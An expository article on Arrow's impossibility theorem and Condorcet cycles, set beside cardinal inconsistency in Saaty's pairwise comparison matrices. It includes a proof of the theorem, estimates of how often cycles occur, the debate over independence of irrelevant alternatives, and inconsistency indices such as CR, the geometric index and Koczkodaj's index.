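# What Arrow's impossibility theorem says about preference cycles and about inconsistent pairwise weights

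## Cycles in order and contradictions in strength

Arrow's impossibility theorem is a result in social choice theory, which studies how a group can combine its members' preferences into one collective preference. In 1950, the American economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that, with three or more options, no procedure for combining people's rankings can meet all of a short list of conditions that each look reasonable.

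A ranking shows which options someone prefers, but not by how much. Many decision methods therefore also ask how many times better one option is than another. The best known is the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. Saaty and his colleagues later argued that such methods escape Arrow's theorem, because the theorem is about rankings and these methods use ratios. Whether this argument is right depends on what sort of contradiction the theorem concerns, and on whose contradiction it is.

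Kułakowski (2017), in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*, traces the practice of asking only which of two options is better to Ramon Llull, who proposed a voting system based on it in the thirteenth century, and to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Louis Thurstone began to record how strong each preference was. The two approaches then developed in parallel, each with its own notion of when a set of answers is inconsistent.

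### Preferences, rankings and cycles

A preference relation records, for pairs of options, whether a person finds one at least as good as the other. The person strictly prefers A to B if they find A at least as good as B but do not find B at least as good as A. They are indifferent if they find each at least as good as the other.

Such a relation is a weak ordering, meaning a ranking from best to worst that allows ties, if it is complete and transitive. It is complete if it compares every pair of options. It is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that take a preference profile as input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) defines a profile as a list of weak orderings, one for each person, all over the same options.

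A complete relation that is not transitive contains an ordinal cycle, which is a chain of preferences that returns to its start and includes at least one strict preference. In the simplest cycle, a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking fits these preferences, because whichever option is ranked first, the person prefers another option to it. Many authors use "intransitivity" to mean an ordinal cycle.

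Preferences can form a cycle even when each one makes sense by itself. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) has a shopper choosing between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because the only difference she sees is that box 1 has the nicer red ball. She prefers box 2 to box 3 on the green ball alone, and box 3 to box 1 on the blue ball alone. Another example uses 1,000 cups of coffee, the first unsweetened and each of the others with one more grain of sugar than the last. The drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and so is indifferent between them, but clearly prefers the unsweetened cup to the one with 999 grains. That one strict preference and the indifferences between neighbouring cups form a cycle.

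Many theorists nevertheless regard transitivity as a requirement of rationality, and the best-known argument for it is the money pump. Suppose a collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap that she prefers. If she starts with A, a dealer can swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She then has A again but is 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can start again. Critics dispute the argument's assumption that she will always pay something for a preferred swap, whatever has happened before.

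### Judgments of strength

A comparison matrix is a table of ratios in which the entry a_ij is a judge's estimate of how many times better option i is than option j. It follows that a_ji = 1/a_ij, and every option scores 1 against itself. With n options, the judge must make n(n−1)/2 comparisons. On Saaty's scale, the answers run from 1, for equal preference, to 9, for absolute preference, together with their reciprocals. Every comparison matrix defines a preference relation in which the judge prefers i to j when a_ij is greater than 1 and is indifferent when it equals 1. This relation is complete, because every pair of options has an entry, but it need not be transitive.

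Ratios bring a further requirement. A matrix is cardinally consistent if

a_ij × a_jk = a_ik for every three options i, j and k.

Greco, Siraj and Lundy, in *Preference Analysis Using Random Spanning Trees*, describe a car buyer for whom price matters twice as much as speed, and speed three times as much as looks. Consistency then requires price to matter six times as much as looks. If the buyer says "three times" instead, the order is still clear (price, speed, looks), but the strengths contradict each other. *Recent advances on inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons* (2015) describes consistency as "cardinal transitivity", meaning that every indirect comparison between two options gives exactly the same strength as the direct one.

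The triad ratio expresses the size of the misfit in one number:

t = a_ij × a_jk / a_ik.

The value t equals 1 when the three judgments agree, and for the car buyer it is 2 × 3 / 3 = 2. Listing the options in reverse order turns t into 1/t, so Csató and Bozóki (2026) use the larger of the two in *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications*. They present this as the only natural way to order sets of three judgments by their inconsistency.

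In a currency market, t is the factor by which a trader's money grows on each circuit of exchanges. Suppose one unit of currency 1 buys two units of currency 2, one unit of currency 2 buys three of currency 3, and one unit of currency 1 buys three of currency 3 directly. A trader who starts with one unit of currency 1 and goes from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1 ends with two units, so t is 2. *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) also uses exchange rates as an example, where a single price list can explain all the rates only if no such circuit yields a profit.

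They also take logarithms, which turn ratios into differences. Write x_ij for log a_ij. Then x_ji = −x_ij, and the condition for consistency becomes

x_ij + x_jk + x_ki = 0.

The left-hand side is log t. When the weights are consistent, the gains and losses around any three options add up to 0, like the changes in height on a walk that ends where it began. With logarithms to base 2, the car buyer's add up to 1.

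A matrix of pairwise ratios is consistent, meaning that a_ij × a_jk = a_ik for all i, j and k, exactly when there are positive weights w_1, …, w_n such that a_ij = w_i / w_j for every pair. If such weights exist, the matrix is consistent because w_i/w_j × w_j/w_k = w_i/w_k. To show that every consistent matrix has such weights, Ramík and Vlach, in *Measuring Consistency and Inconsistency of Pair Comparison Systems*, use the row geometric mean, which sets w_i to the nth root of the product of the n entries in row i. The ratio w_i / w_j is then the nth root of the product of a_ik / a_jk over all n columns k. Each of these factors equals a_ik × a_kj, which is a_ij in a consistent matrix, so the nth root of their product is also a_ij.

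The same formula also produces scores when the matrix is inconsistent, though no scores can then reproduce all the judgments. *A characterization of the Logarithmic Least Squares Method* (Csató, 2017) studies the row geometric mean under the name in its title. The method picks the weights for which the differences between their logarithms come closest, in squared error, to the logarithms of the judgments.

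### Why one implies the other and not the reverse

Cardinal consistency implies transitivity. If a judge prefers option 1 to option 2 and option 2 to option 3, then a12 and a23 are both greater than 1. Consistency makes a13 their product, which is also greater than 1, so the judge prefers option 1 to option 3. The same argument covers indifference, with "at least 1" in place of "greater than 1". It also extends to chains of any length, because each entry in a consistent matrix is a ratio of two weights, so the judge's preferences follow the order of the weights.

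The converse is false, as this example with three options shows. The last column gives each option's score, the geometric mean of its row, scaled so that the scores add up to 1.

| Judgments | t | Order | Scores of options 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a12 = 2, a23 = 3, a13 = 6 | 1 | 1 over 2 over 3 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| a12 = 2, a23 = 3, a13 = 3 | 2 | 1 over 2 over 3 | 0.53, 0.33, 0.14 |
| a12 = 2, a23 = 2, a31 = 2 | 8 | cycle | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

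With a13 = 3, the matrix is transitive but inconsistent. The scores keep the judge's order and spread the inconsistency evenly, changing each of the three ratios by a factor of about 1.26, the cube root of 2. Option 1 scores 1.59 times as high as option 2 instead of twice as high, and 3.78 times as high as option 3 instead of three times.

When a12, a23 and a31 all equal 2, the judge has expressed three clear preferences and the method returns a three-way tie. Csató and Bozóki call it an ordinal violation when a judge prefers one option to another but the preferred option does not receive a higher weight. The tie violates all three preferences in this sense. A different method could break the tie, but any set of scores would still violate at least one of the preferences, because scores produce a ranking and no ranking fits a cycle.

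The size of t does not distinguish these situations. If a12, a23 and a31 all equal 1.1, the judgments form a cycle, yet t is only 1.33, well below the car buyer's 2. By this measure, a mild cycle can therefore look more consistent than a ranking without a cycle that has one exaggerated or understated ratio. *An Overview and Comparison of Axiomatization Structures Regarding Inconsistency Indices' Properties* (2024) distinguishes ordinal inconsistency, which always brings cardinal inconsistency with it, from cardinal inconsistency, which can occur alone.

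Judges are often cardinally inconsistent partly because few of the possible matrices are consistent. On Saaty's scale each judgment has 17 possible values, so four options, which need six judgments, allow 24,137,569 different matrices. *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices* (Obata and Shiraishi, 2026) reports that only 343 of them, about one in 70,000, are consistent. This is partly because the scale stops at 9. A judge who rates A over B at 3 and B over C at 5 would need to rate A over C at 15 to be consistent. Real judges do not choose at random, but *Refined thresholds for inconsistency* (2025) reports that matrices from actual decisions are usually inconsistent too.

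The car buyer cannot fall victim to the stamp collector's money pump, because no series of swaps, each for something the buyer likes better, leads back to the start. It would therefore be odd to treat all these people like the stamp collector. Greco and colleagues go further and treat inconsistent ratios as information, since someone whose answers fit several sets of weights may hold several views of the matter at once. That reading is more attractive for ratios than for cycles, because a person can easily be sure that one thing matters more than another but unsure how much more.

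### One person's contradictions and a group's

Each contradiction so far has come from a single judge. Obata and Shiraishi point out that a judge makes each comparison separately, so a lapse of attention or an ambiguous question can reverse one answer and create a cycle. The remedy then is to ask again, as Saaty recommended for matrices that are too inconsistent.

A majority can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A even when every voter's ranking is transitive. The cycle comes from the rule that combines the rankings, not from any voter's mistake, so asking the voters again would not remove it.

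Arrow's theorem concerns only this second situation. Every ranking in a preference profile is transitive by definition, so the theorem does not cover people with cyclic preferences. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) restates the result as the claim that any rule that meets Arrow's other conditions must turn some profile of transitive rankings into a cyclic group preference.

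The shopper with the ornaments behaves rather like a committee of three, with one member each for red, green and blue. The mathematician Kenneth May used this analogy in 1954 to explain why people in experiments often gave cyclic answers, and Jiang and colleagues also note that one person judging by several criteria can face the same dilemma as a group. Arrow's theorem may then apply to a single person, with criteria in place of voters. But it would constrain only the step from several rankings to one. It has no bearing on whether a judge who says "twice", "three times" and "three times" has chosen the right numbers.

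### The claim in dispute

Summarising Kirti Peniwati's doctoral research, Saaty and Vargas (1996) wrote in *Examples of Difficulties with Ordinal Preference That Disappear with Cardinal Preference* that Arrow's theorem "deals exclusively with ordinal comparisons" and is "no longer an impossibility" when the comparisons are cardinal. At the same conference, Peniwati (1996) argued in *The Analytic Hierarchy Process* that Saaty's method "negates Arrow's impossibility" when the judgments are consistent enough.

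Consistency is a stricter condition than transitivity, since every consistent matrix is transitive but very few transitive matrices are consistent. Saaty and Vargas, whose argument relies heavily on consistency, wrongly call it "a more general property than transitivity".

They correctly describe what Arrow's theorem takes as input, but their conclusion is disputable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that an impossibility remains even with cardinal utilities unless one person's strengths of preference can be compared with another's. Consistency alone does not make them comparable, because it removes contradictions within each judge's answers, while the cycles in Arrow's theorem arise from combining the rankings of people who are each consistent.

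## Condorcet's three voters and Arrow's theorem

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority can contradict itself even when none of the voters do. The smallest example has three voters and three options:

| | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Voter 2 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Voter 3 | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | none | A | B | C |

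Each voter's preferences are transitive. Voter 2, for instance, prefers B to C and C to A, and also prefers B to A. But the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each time by two votes to one. In this cycle, known as Condorcet's paradox, the group has no best option, because whichever option it picks, two of the three voters prefer the same alternative to it.

A committee could still reach a decision by voting on two options at a time, but the result would depend on the order of the votes, so whoever sets the agenda could choose the winner. If the committee starts with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with C against A, C wins and then loses to B.

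This helps explain why Arrow wanted group preferences to be transitive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he first argued that rational choice requires transitivity, and the economist James Buchanan objected that a group need not meet a standard meant for individuals. In 1963, Arrow gave a different reason, that transitivity makes the group's choice independent of the path to it.

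### The theorem

Condorcet studied one voting method. Arrow instead listed what a good method should do and asked which methods do it. In his framework there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two. A rule assigns a group preference relation to each profile that it accepts. Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule accepts every possible profile of weak orderings.
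- **Ordering:** the group preference is always complete and transitive.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every voter strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA):** if every voter ranks x and y the same way in two profiles, the group also ranks x and y the same way in both.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no voter whose strict preferences the group shares in every profile.

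Three options allow 13 weak orderings, so three voters have 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 possible profiles. A rule must give a group ranking for every profile, and IIA links those rankings. For example, the voters in Condorcet's profile could each move only B, so that voter 1 ranks the options B, A, C, voter 2 ranks them C, A, B, and voter 3 ranks them B, C, A. Voter 1 still prefers A to C and the other two still prefer C to A, so IIA requires the group to rank A and C the same way in both profiles.

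Majority rule meets this requirement because a majority vote between A and C does not depend on B. It also meets every other condition except ordering.

### A proof

The main step of the following proof uses Condorcet's three rankings. A coalition, meaning any set of voters, is decisive if, for every pair of options x and y, the group strictly prefers x to y whenever all the coalition's members do, whatever the other voters think. By weak Pareto, the coalition of all voters is decisive. A dictator is a decisive coalition of one. The proof assumes the first four conditions and shows that there must be a dictator.

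**Step 1. A coalition that wins once against everyone else is decisive.** Suppose that in some profile everyone in a coalition G prefers x to y, everyone else prefers y to x, and the group prefers x to y. By *IIA*, the group then prefers x to y in every profile where voters split the same way over x and y.

Take a third option z. Let G's members rank x over y over z, and let all other voters put y above both x and z. The group prefers x to y because the voters split over x and y as before, and it prefers y to z because every voter does (*weak Pareto*). It therefore prefers x to z (*transitivity*). This holds however the other voters rank x against z, so the group prefers x to z whenever all members of G do (*IIA*).

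A similar argument replaces x instead of y. Let the members of G rank z over x over y, and let all other voters put x below both y and z. The group prefers z to x by weak Pareto and x to y as before, so it prefers z to y by transitivity. By IIA, it prefers z to y whenever all members of G do. Each argument replaces one option in the pair, so repeating them covers every pair, and G is decisive.

**Step 2: a decisive coalition of two or more contains a smaller one.** Split a decisive coalition into two parts, G1 and G2, with at least one voter in each. Give Condorcet's rankings to the voters:

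- members of G1 rank A, B, C;
- members of G2 rank B, C, A;
- all other voters, if there are any, rank C, A, B.

All members of G1 and G2 prefer B to C, so the group does too. If the group prefers A to C, G1 has won against everyone else, because only G1 has that preference, and by step 1 it is decisive by itself. Otherwise, because the group ranking is complete, the group finds C at least as good as A. Since it prefers B to C, it must then prefer B to A (*transitivity*). Only G2 prefers B to A, so G2 is decisive by itself.

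Either way, a smaller coalition is decisive. Because the number of voters is finite, repeating step 2 eventually leaves a decisive coalition of one voter, who is a dictator.

The proof needs both marked conditions. Under majority rule with three voters, any two voters are decisive but no single voter is. Step 2 fails in this case because the group preference is not transitive. Without IIA, step 1 fails because a coalition's victory in one profile does not imply that it wins in any other.

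### Cycles through every option

The same construction can also produce cycles directly. In *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, D'Antoni (2024) gives a simple procedure that finds a profile with a contradictory result for any non-dictatorial rule that meets Arrow's other conditions. Ori Livson and Mikhail Prokopenko extend the method from strict rankings to rankings with ties in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*.

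The first step is to show that such a rule either treats all pairs of options alike when no voter is indifferent or produces a cycle. The next is to find a smallest coalition that can win against everyone else. If it has only one member, that voter is a dictator or there is again a cycle. If it has more, the proof splits it in two and assigns Condorcet's rankings as in step 2. The group prefers B to C because both parts do. Neither part can win alone, so the group also prefers C to A and A to B, which completes a cycle. For majority rule with three voters, the smallest winning coalition has two members, and this construction gives Condorcet's own profile.

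Livson and Prokopenko prove that any rule that meets Arrow's conditions other than ordering produces, for some profile, a cycle that runs through every option. This matters because a cycle among only three options might do little harm if the group preferred a fourth to all of them. With four options and majority rule, one profile that produces a full cycle consists of the rankings A, B, C, D; B, C, D, A; and D, A, B, C. The group unanimously prefers B to C, and by two votes to one it prefers A to B, C to D, and D to A, so every option loses to another and none ranks first.

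### How many profiles fail

Arrow's theorem guarantees only that at least one profile produces a problem such as a cycle. Without ties, each voter can rank three options in six ways, so n voters have 6^n possible profiles. For 20 voters, that is more than three quadrillion. If only one of them led to a cycle, the theorem would hardly matter in practice.

For majority rule, the share is much larger. Three voters produce a cycle if they hold Condorcet's three rankings, or the same three reversed, whichever voter holds which. This occurs in 12 of 216 profiles, or 5.6%. In 1952, the French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud calculated that the share approaches about 8.8% as the electorate grows, according to *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem* (Koehler and Mossel, 2020). The share also grows with the number of options, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice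 Theory*.

In 2002, the mathematician Gil Kalai showed that, within one class of rules satisfying IIA, any rule that almost never produces a cycle is close to a dictatorship. His result covers three options and balanced rules, under which each option beats each other option in exactly half of all profiles. If such a rule produces a cycle in less than a share ε of profiles, it agrees with some dictatorship in all but a share Kε of them, where K is a constant that does not depend on the number of voters.

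Mossel (2009), in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, removed the requirement of balance and allowed any number of options. This required a list of all the rules that satisfy IIA and never produce a cycle, because without balance some of them are not dictatorships. For example, a rule that always puts C last and decides between A and B by majority vote has no dictator, but it violates weak Pareto because C stays last even if everyone prefers it. Mossel shows that, when there are no ties, all such rules sort the options into tiers in a fixed order. Within each tier of three or more, one voter's ranking or its reverse determines the order, while a tier of two can be ordered by any method.

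Mossel proved that if any other rule satisfies IIA and differs from every rule on this list in at least a share ε of profiles, it must produce a cycle in at least a share exp(−C/ε^21) of profiles, where C is a constant. This bound does not depend on the number of voters, but it is extremely small. Keller (2010), in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, raised it to a constant times ε³ for a fixed number of options and showed that this is close to the best possible. Keller acknowledges that the constant is still tiny, so these theorems show that cycles remain possible in large electorates but do not give a useful estimate of how often they occur. Mossel also cites a more informative result, that majority rule has the lowest probability of a cycle among balanced rules under which no single voter has much influence. The lowest probability such rules can achieve in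 a large electorate is therefore about 8.8%.

These calculations assume that voters choose their rankings independently and that all rankings are equally likely. Real voters influence one another. Koehler and Mossel study a model in which each voter is still equally likely to hold any ranking, but profiles with less disagreement are more probable. A parameter β sets the strength of this effect. By their formula, with three options and a large electorate, the probability that majority rule produces a cycle is 8.8% when β is 0, 3.9% when β is 0.5, and zero when β is above 0.75.

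Below 0.75, every rule that satisfies IIA has a chance of a cycle that does not vanish as the electorate grows, unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or almost always puts the same option first or last. Above 0.75, the chance of a cycle under majority rule shrinks exponentially with the number of voters. The deciding factor here is agreement across the whole electorate. In a second model, where each voter influences only one other, there is no such threshold, and the risk of a cycle remains at any fixed strength of influence.

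Arrow's theorem is therefore a more serious practical problem for a divided electorate than for one that largely agrees. Cycles do occur in practice, and Koehler and Mossel mention one among Danish voters choosing between three candidates for prime minister. But all these results count profiles and don't measure how strongly voters feel, so a cycle of weak preferences counts as much as a cycle of strong ones.

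### Failing without a cycle

Arrow's theorem implies that group preferences can form cycles only for rules that keep his other conditions, and many rules do not. The best known of these is Borda's rule, devised by Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet. With three options, the rule gives an option three points each time a voter ranks it first, two for second and one for third. The group ranking follows the totals, and because the totals are numbers, it can never form a cycle.

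In Condorcet's profile, each option comes first once, second once and third once, so all three tie with a score of 6 under Borda's rule. The row geometric mean likewise gave the options equal scores for the judge whose three preferences formed an evenly balanced cycle.

In the second profile used above to illustrate IIA, the rankings are B, A, C; C, A, B; and B, C, A. The totals are 7 for B, 6 for C and 5 for A. The group was indifferent between A and C before but now prefers C to A, although no voter has changed their mind about A and C. Borda's rule therefore violates IIA.

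Other rules fail in other ways, and most of them never produce a cycle:

| Rule | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | Ordering: preferences can form a cycle |
| Rank x over y only if every voter does | Ordering: some pairs remain unranked |
| Borda's rule | IIA |
| Rank options by number of first places | IIA and weak Pareto |
| Always use the same fixed ranking | Weak Pareto |
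| Copy one voter's ranking | Non-dictatorship |

Ranking options by their number of first-place votes violates weak Pareto, because two options that nobody ranks first tie even if every voter prefers one to the other.

Majority rule can also avoid cycles if voters' preferences are sufficiently alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three bears choosing the temperature of their porridge. Papa bear prefers hot to warm to cold, Mama bear prefers cold to warm to hot, and Baby bear prefers warm to hot to cold. The majority ranking is warm, hot, cold. These preferences are single-peaked, which means that the options can be arranged in a line so that each voter likes options less the further they lie from the voter's favourite in either direction. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority rule always gives a transitive ranking when preferences are single-peaked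 and the number of voters is odd. Condorcet's profile is not single-peaked under any arrangement of its three options, because single-peaked voters never rank the middle option last, and each of Condorcet's options is ranked last by one voter.

### Why strength of preference cannot appear

Arrow's rules take only rankings as input, so they must treat the car buyer's inconsistent answers exactly like consistent ones. The ranking is price first, speed second and looks third in both cases, and it leaves out the strengths of preference, which is where the inconsistent answers contradict each other.

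The profile also omits the size of a disagreement between voters. If one voter slightly prefers A to B and another finds B vastly better, the profile records only that the first ranks A above B and the second ranks B above A.

Arrow deliberately left out strength of preference. He wrote that it "seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another, because even if each person's strength of preference could be measured, nothing would show how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh someone else's. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, adds a practical reason. Offering someone a choice between A and B tests whether they prefer A, but there is no comparable test of how much they prefer it. Choices between lotteries come closest, but they also reflect attitudes to risk.

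### The arguments over IIA

Borda's rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except IIA, so giving up that condition is one way out of the theorem. Whether to give it up is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists have said surprisingly little in defence of IIA.

Arrow illustrated IIA with an election in which a candidate dies after the vote. He argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on how people ranked the dead candidate. This is plausible, but IIA is a different requirement. It covers cases where preferences change and the options stay the same, whereas a candidate's death removes an option and leaves everyone's preferences unchanged.

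Arrow later argued that a group can observe people's preferences only among available options. The political scientist Gerry Mackie replied that IIA excludes preferences about available options too. In the 2000 US presidential election, it would be reasonable to ignore voters' views of Abraham Lincoln when comparing George W. Bush with Al Gore. But IIA also excludes their views of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot and whom voters could rank as easily as Bush and Gore.

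A better argument for IIA is that it prevents spoilers. Maskin gives an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries. In it, 40% of voters rank Trump over Kasich over Rubio, 35% rank Kasich over Trump over Rubio, and 25% rank Rubio over Kasich over Trump. If the candidate with the most first-place votes wins, Trump wins with 40%, although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to Trump. If Rubio's supporters had ranked Kasich first and Rubio last, Kasich would have won with 60%. No voter ranks Kasich and Trump differently in the two cases, so a rule that satisfies IIA must rank them the same way in both.

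Defenders of IIA also argue that it limits strategic voting. Another of Maskin's examples illustrates the problem, though he uses it to make the opposite case. It has 100 voters and uses Borda's rule:

| 45 voters | 55 voters | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B, A, C | 245 | 255 | 100 |
| A, C, B | B, A, C | 245 | 210 | 145 |

Suppose the first row shows everyone's true preferences. B wins, but the 45 voters who prefer A can make A win by pretending to like B least. The political scientist Iain McLean concluded that voting methods without IIA are open to "gross manipulability". Borda reportedly answered the same complaint by saying his scheme was meant for honest people.

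Maskin instead supposes that the voters in both rows are honest. The 45 voters prefer A to B in both rows, but in the second they also place C between them, which suggests that they see a larger gap between A and B. If a voter's three utilities are r > s > t, the gap between A and B is r − t when C lies between them, but only s − t or r − s when C lies above or below both. An observer with no prior reason to expect any option to be better than another would therefore expect the gap to be larger, on average, when C lies between A and B. A rule that ignores C discards this information.

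He proposes a weaker condition, which requires the group to rank two options the same way in two profiles only if each voter ranks them the same way in both, with the same number of other options between them. This still prevents the spoiler in the primary example, since Rubio's supporters do not place Rubio between Kasich and Trump in either case. Borda's rule is the only method that meets this condition together with several others that most voting methods meet. The original proof treats the electorate as a continuum, but *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to a finite number of voters.

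This is a good argument that rankings contain some information about strength of preference, but the information is imprecise. A voter may place C between A and B and still care very little about the difference between A and B. Borda's rule also weighs voters against one another. As Maskin notes, one voter who ranks A two places above B cancels out two voters who each rank B one place above A. Giving up IIA in this way therefore brings back the comparison between people's strengths of preference that Arrow wanted to avoid.

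The economist Marc Fleurbaey objects to IIA on grounds of fairness. Suppose Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. Many people would think better of this division if neither envied the other, meaning that neither would rather swap baskets. Checking this requires knowing how Ann and Bob each rank the division against the swap. But if the group is choosing between this division and one that moves some fruit from Bob to Ann, the swap is a third option, so IIA forbids the group to consider how Ann and Bob rank it.

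*Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) concludes that IIA is plausibly too strong and notes that no ranked voting method in practical use satisfies it. The paper discusses a weaker principle for elections, Independence of Irrelevant Defeats. Under this principle, if A wins, changing the margin between two candidates other than A and B should not make B win instead. For ratio judgments, the corresponding step is to replace IIA with ratio independence, which lets the group ranking of two options depend on how many times better each person finds one than the other.

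## One person's comparison matrix and the indices that measure its inconsistency

Users of Saaty's Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP) test each person's ratio judgments for contradictions. The tests mostly measure contradictions in how strongly the person prefers one option to another. They were not designed to find cycles, and judgments that contain a cycle can pass them.

### From judgments to weights

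The AHP breaks a decision into a hierarchy, with a goal at the top, criteria below it and options at the bottom. Someone choosing a house might use price, location and size as criteria. The buyer compares the houses two at a time on each criterion, then compares the criteria two at a time. With four houses and three criteria, this takes three matrices of six judgments each and a fourth matrix of three judgments, or 21 judgments in all. The method derives a set of weights from each matrix. A house's final score is the sum of its weights under the three criteria, each multiplied by that criterion's weight. Tests of inconsistency apply to one matrix at a time.

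Saaty's way of deriving the weights is easiest to follow when the matrix is consistent, so that a_ij = w_i / w_j. Multiplying any entry in row i by the weight of the option in its column then gives a_ij × w_j = w_i. Each comparison yields the same estimate of option i's weight, and the n estimates in the row add up to n × w_i. When the judgments are inconsistent, the estimates disagree. Saaty chooses the weights for which the estimates in every row still add up to the same multiple of that row's weight:

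a_i1 × w_1 + … + a_in × w_n = λmax × w_i for every option i.

These weights are an eigenvector of the comparison matrix, and λmax is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Apart from scaling, only one set of positive weights satisfies the equation. The eigenvector method gives the same weights as the row geometric mean when there are three options, but the results can differ when there are four or more.

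### Three indices of inconsistency

The number λmax equals n when the matrix is consistent and is larger otherwise. To see why, write p_ij for a_ij × w_j / w_i, the factor by which a judgment exceeds the ratio of the weights. Dividing the equation above by w_i and adding up all the rows gives

n × λmax = n + the sum of (p_ij + 1/p_ij) over all pairs of options.

The quantity p + 1/p equals 2 when p is 1 and is larger for any other positive p. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the right-hand side is at least n², and λmax is at least n. Saaty's consistency index measures the excess:

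CI = (λmax − n) / (n − 1).

To judge whether a CI is high, Saaty divides it by a random index, the average CI of many matrices of the same size filled with random judgments from his scale. This index is 0.58 for three options, 0.90 for four, 1.12 for five and 1.45 for nine. The matrix counts as acceptable if the resulting consistency ratio, CR, is at most 0.1; otherwise, the analyst should ask the judge to reconsider.

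In *A survey of inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons*, Brunelli (2018) describes 16 indices and attributes CR's dominance essentially to history. Two of the alternatives use the triad ratio t directly. The geometric consistency index, which Crawford and Williams proposed in 1985, is meant for use with the row geometric mean. It is one third of the average of (ln t)² over all sets of three options. Its usual limits, chosen to match a CR of 0.1, are 0.31 for three options, 0.35 for four and 0.37 for more.

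Waldemar Koczkodaj's index, from 1993, is 1 − 1/t for three options, where t is again the larger of the triad ratio and its reciprocal. For a larger matrix, it is the highest value among all sets of three, so it depends only on the worst set. *Preference Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Siraj, 2011) gives an example with four options. The judge rates option 1 five times better than option 3 and option 3 four times better than option 4, but option 1 only seven times better than option 4. For this set, t is 20/7 and the index is 0.65, the highest of the four sets. Unlike CR, Koczkodaj's index shows the judge which set of three judgments to re-examine, but it has no generally accepted threshold.

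### Counting circular triads

In 1940, the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed a measure based on the number of circular triads, regardless of how strong the preferences are. A circular triad is a set of three options that form a preference cycle.

There is a quick way to count them when no two options tie. Three options form either a cycle or a ranking, and in a ranking exactly one of them beats both others. An option that wins s of its comparisons beats s(s − 1)/2 pairs of options. Adding these up over all options gives the number of sets that form a ranking, and the remaining sets are circular:

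d = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of s(s − 1)/2 over all options.

Counting cycles of three is enough to detect longer cycles too. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. If the judge also prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If the judge instead prefers A to C, then A, C and D form a cycle. Repeating this argument reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three.

The largest number of circular triads among n options is (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 when n is even. This gives 1 for three options, 2 for four, 5 for five and 20 for eight. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient ζ is 1 minus the actual number divided by this maximum, so it is 1 when there are no cycles. Kułakowski extended it to comparisons with ties, which create more ways for a triad to be intransitive. With four options, ties raise the maximum from 2 to 4, so all four sets of three can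 be intransitive.

### Three matrices with three options

With three options, Saaty's weights spread the inconsistency evenly, so each judgment differs from the ratio of the weights by a factor of the cube root of t. Each row then gives

λmax = 1 + t^(1/3) + t^(−1/3).

All three indices therefore depend only on t. The table gives their values for the car buyer from the first section, a judge with a mild cycle, and a judge with a clear order but highly contradictory preference strengths.

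| a12, a23, a13 | Order | t | λmax | CR | Geometric index | Koczkodaj's index | Circular triads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 3 | 1 over 2 over 3 | 2 | 3.054 | 0.046 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1.2, 1.2, 1/1.2 | cycle | 1.728 | 3.033 | 0.029 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 9, 9, 2 | 1 over 2 over 3 | 40.5 | 4.725 | 1.49 | 4.57 | 0.98 | 0 |

The cyclic matrix has the lowest value on every index of strength. It passes Saaty's test easily, yet its weights form a three-way tie, like those of the stronger cycle in the first section. The third matrix exceeds the test's limit by a factor of almost 15 and is more inconsistent than the average random matrix. But the judge's comparisons all agree on one order, and the weights of 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10 preserve it.

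The third judge has clearly made a mistake. If option 1 is nine times better than option 2, and option 2 is better than option 3, then option 1 should be at least nine times better than option 3, not twice. Brunelli lists a condition that rules out this mistake and is stronger than transitivity but weaker than full consistency. When a judge prefers i to j and j to k, a_ik must be at least as large as both a_ij and a_jk. The car buyer meets this condition and the third judge does not.

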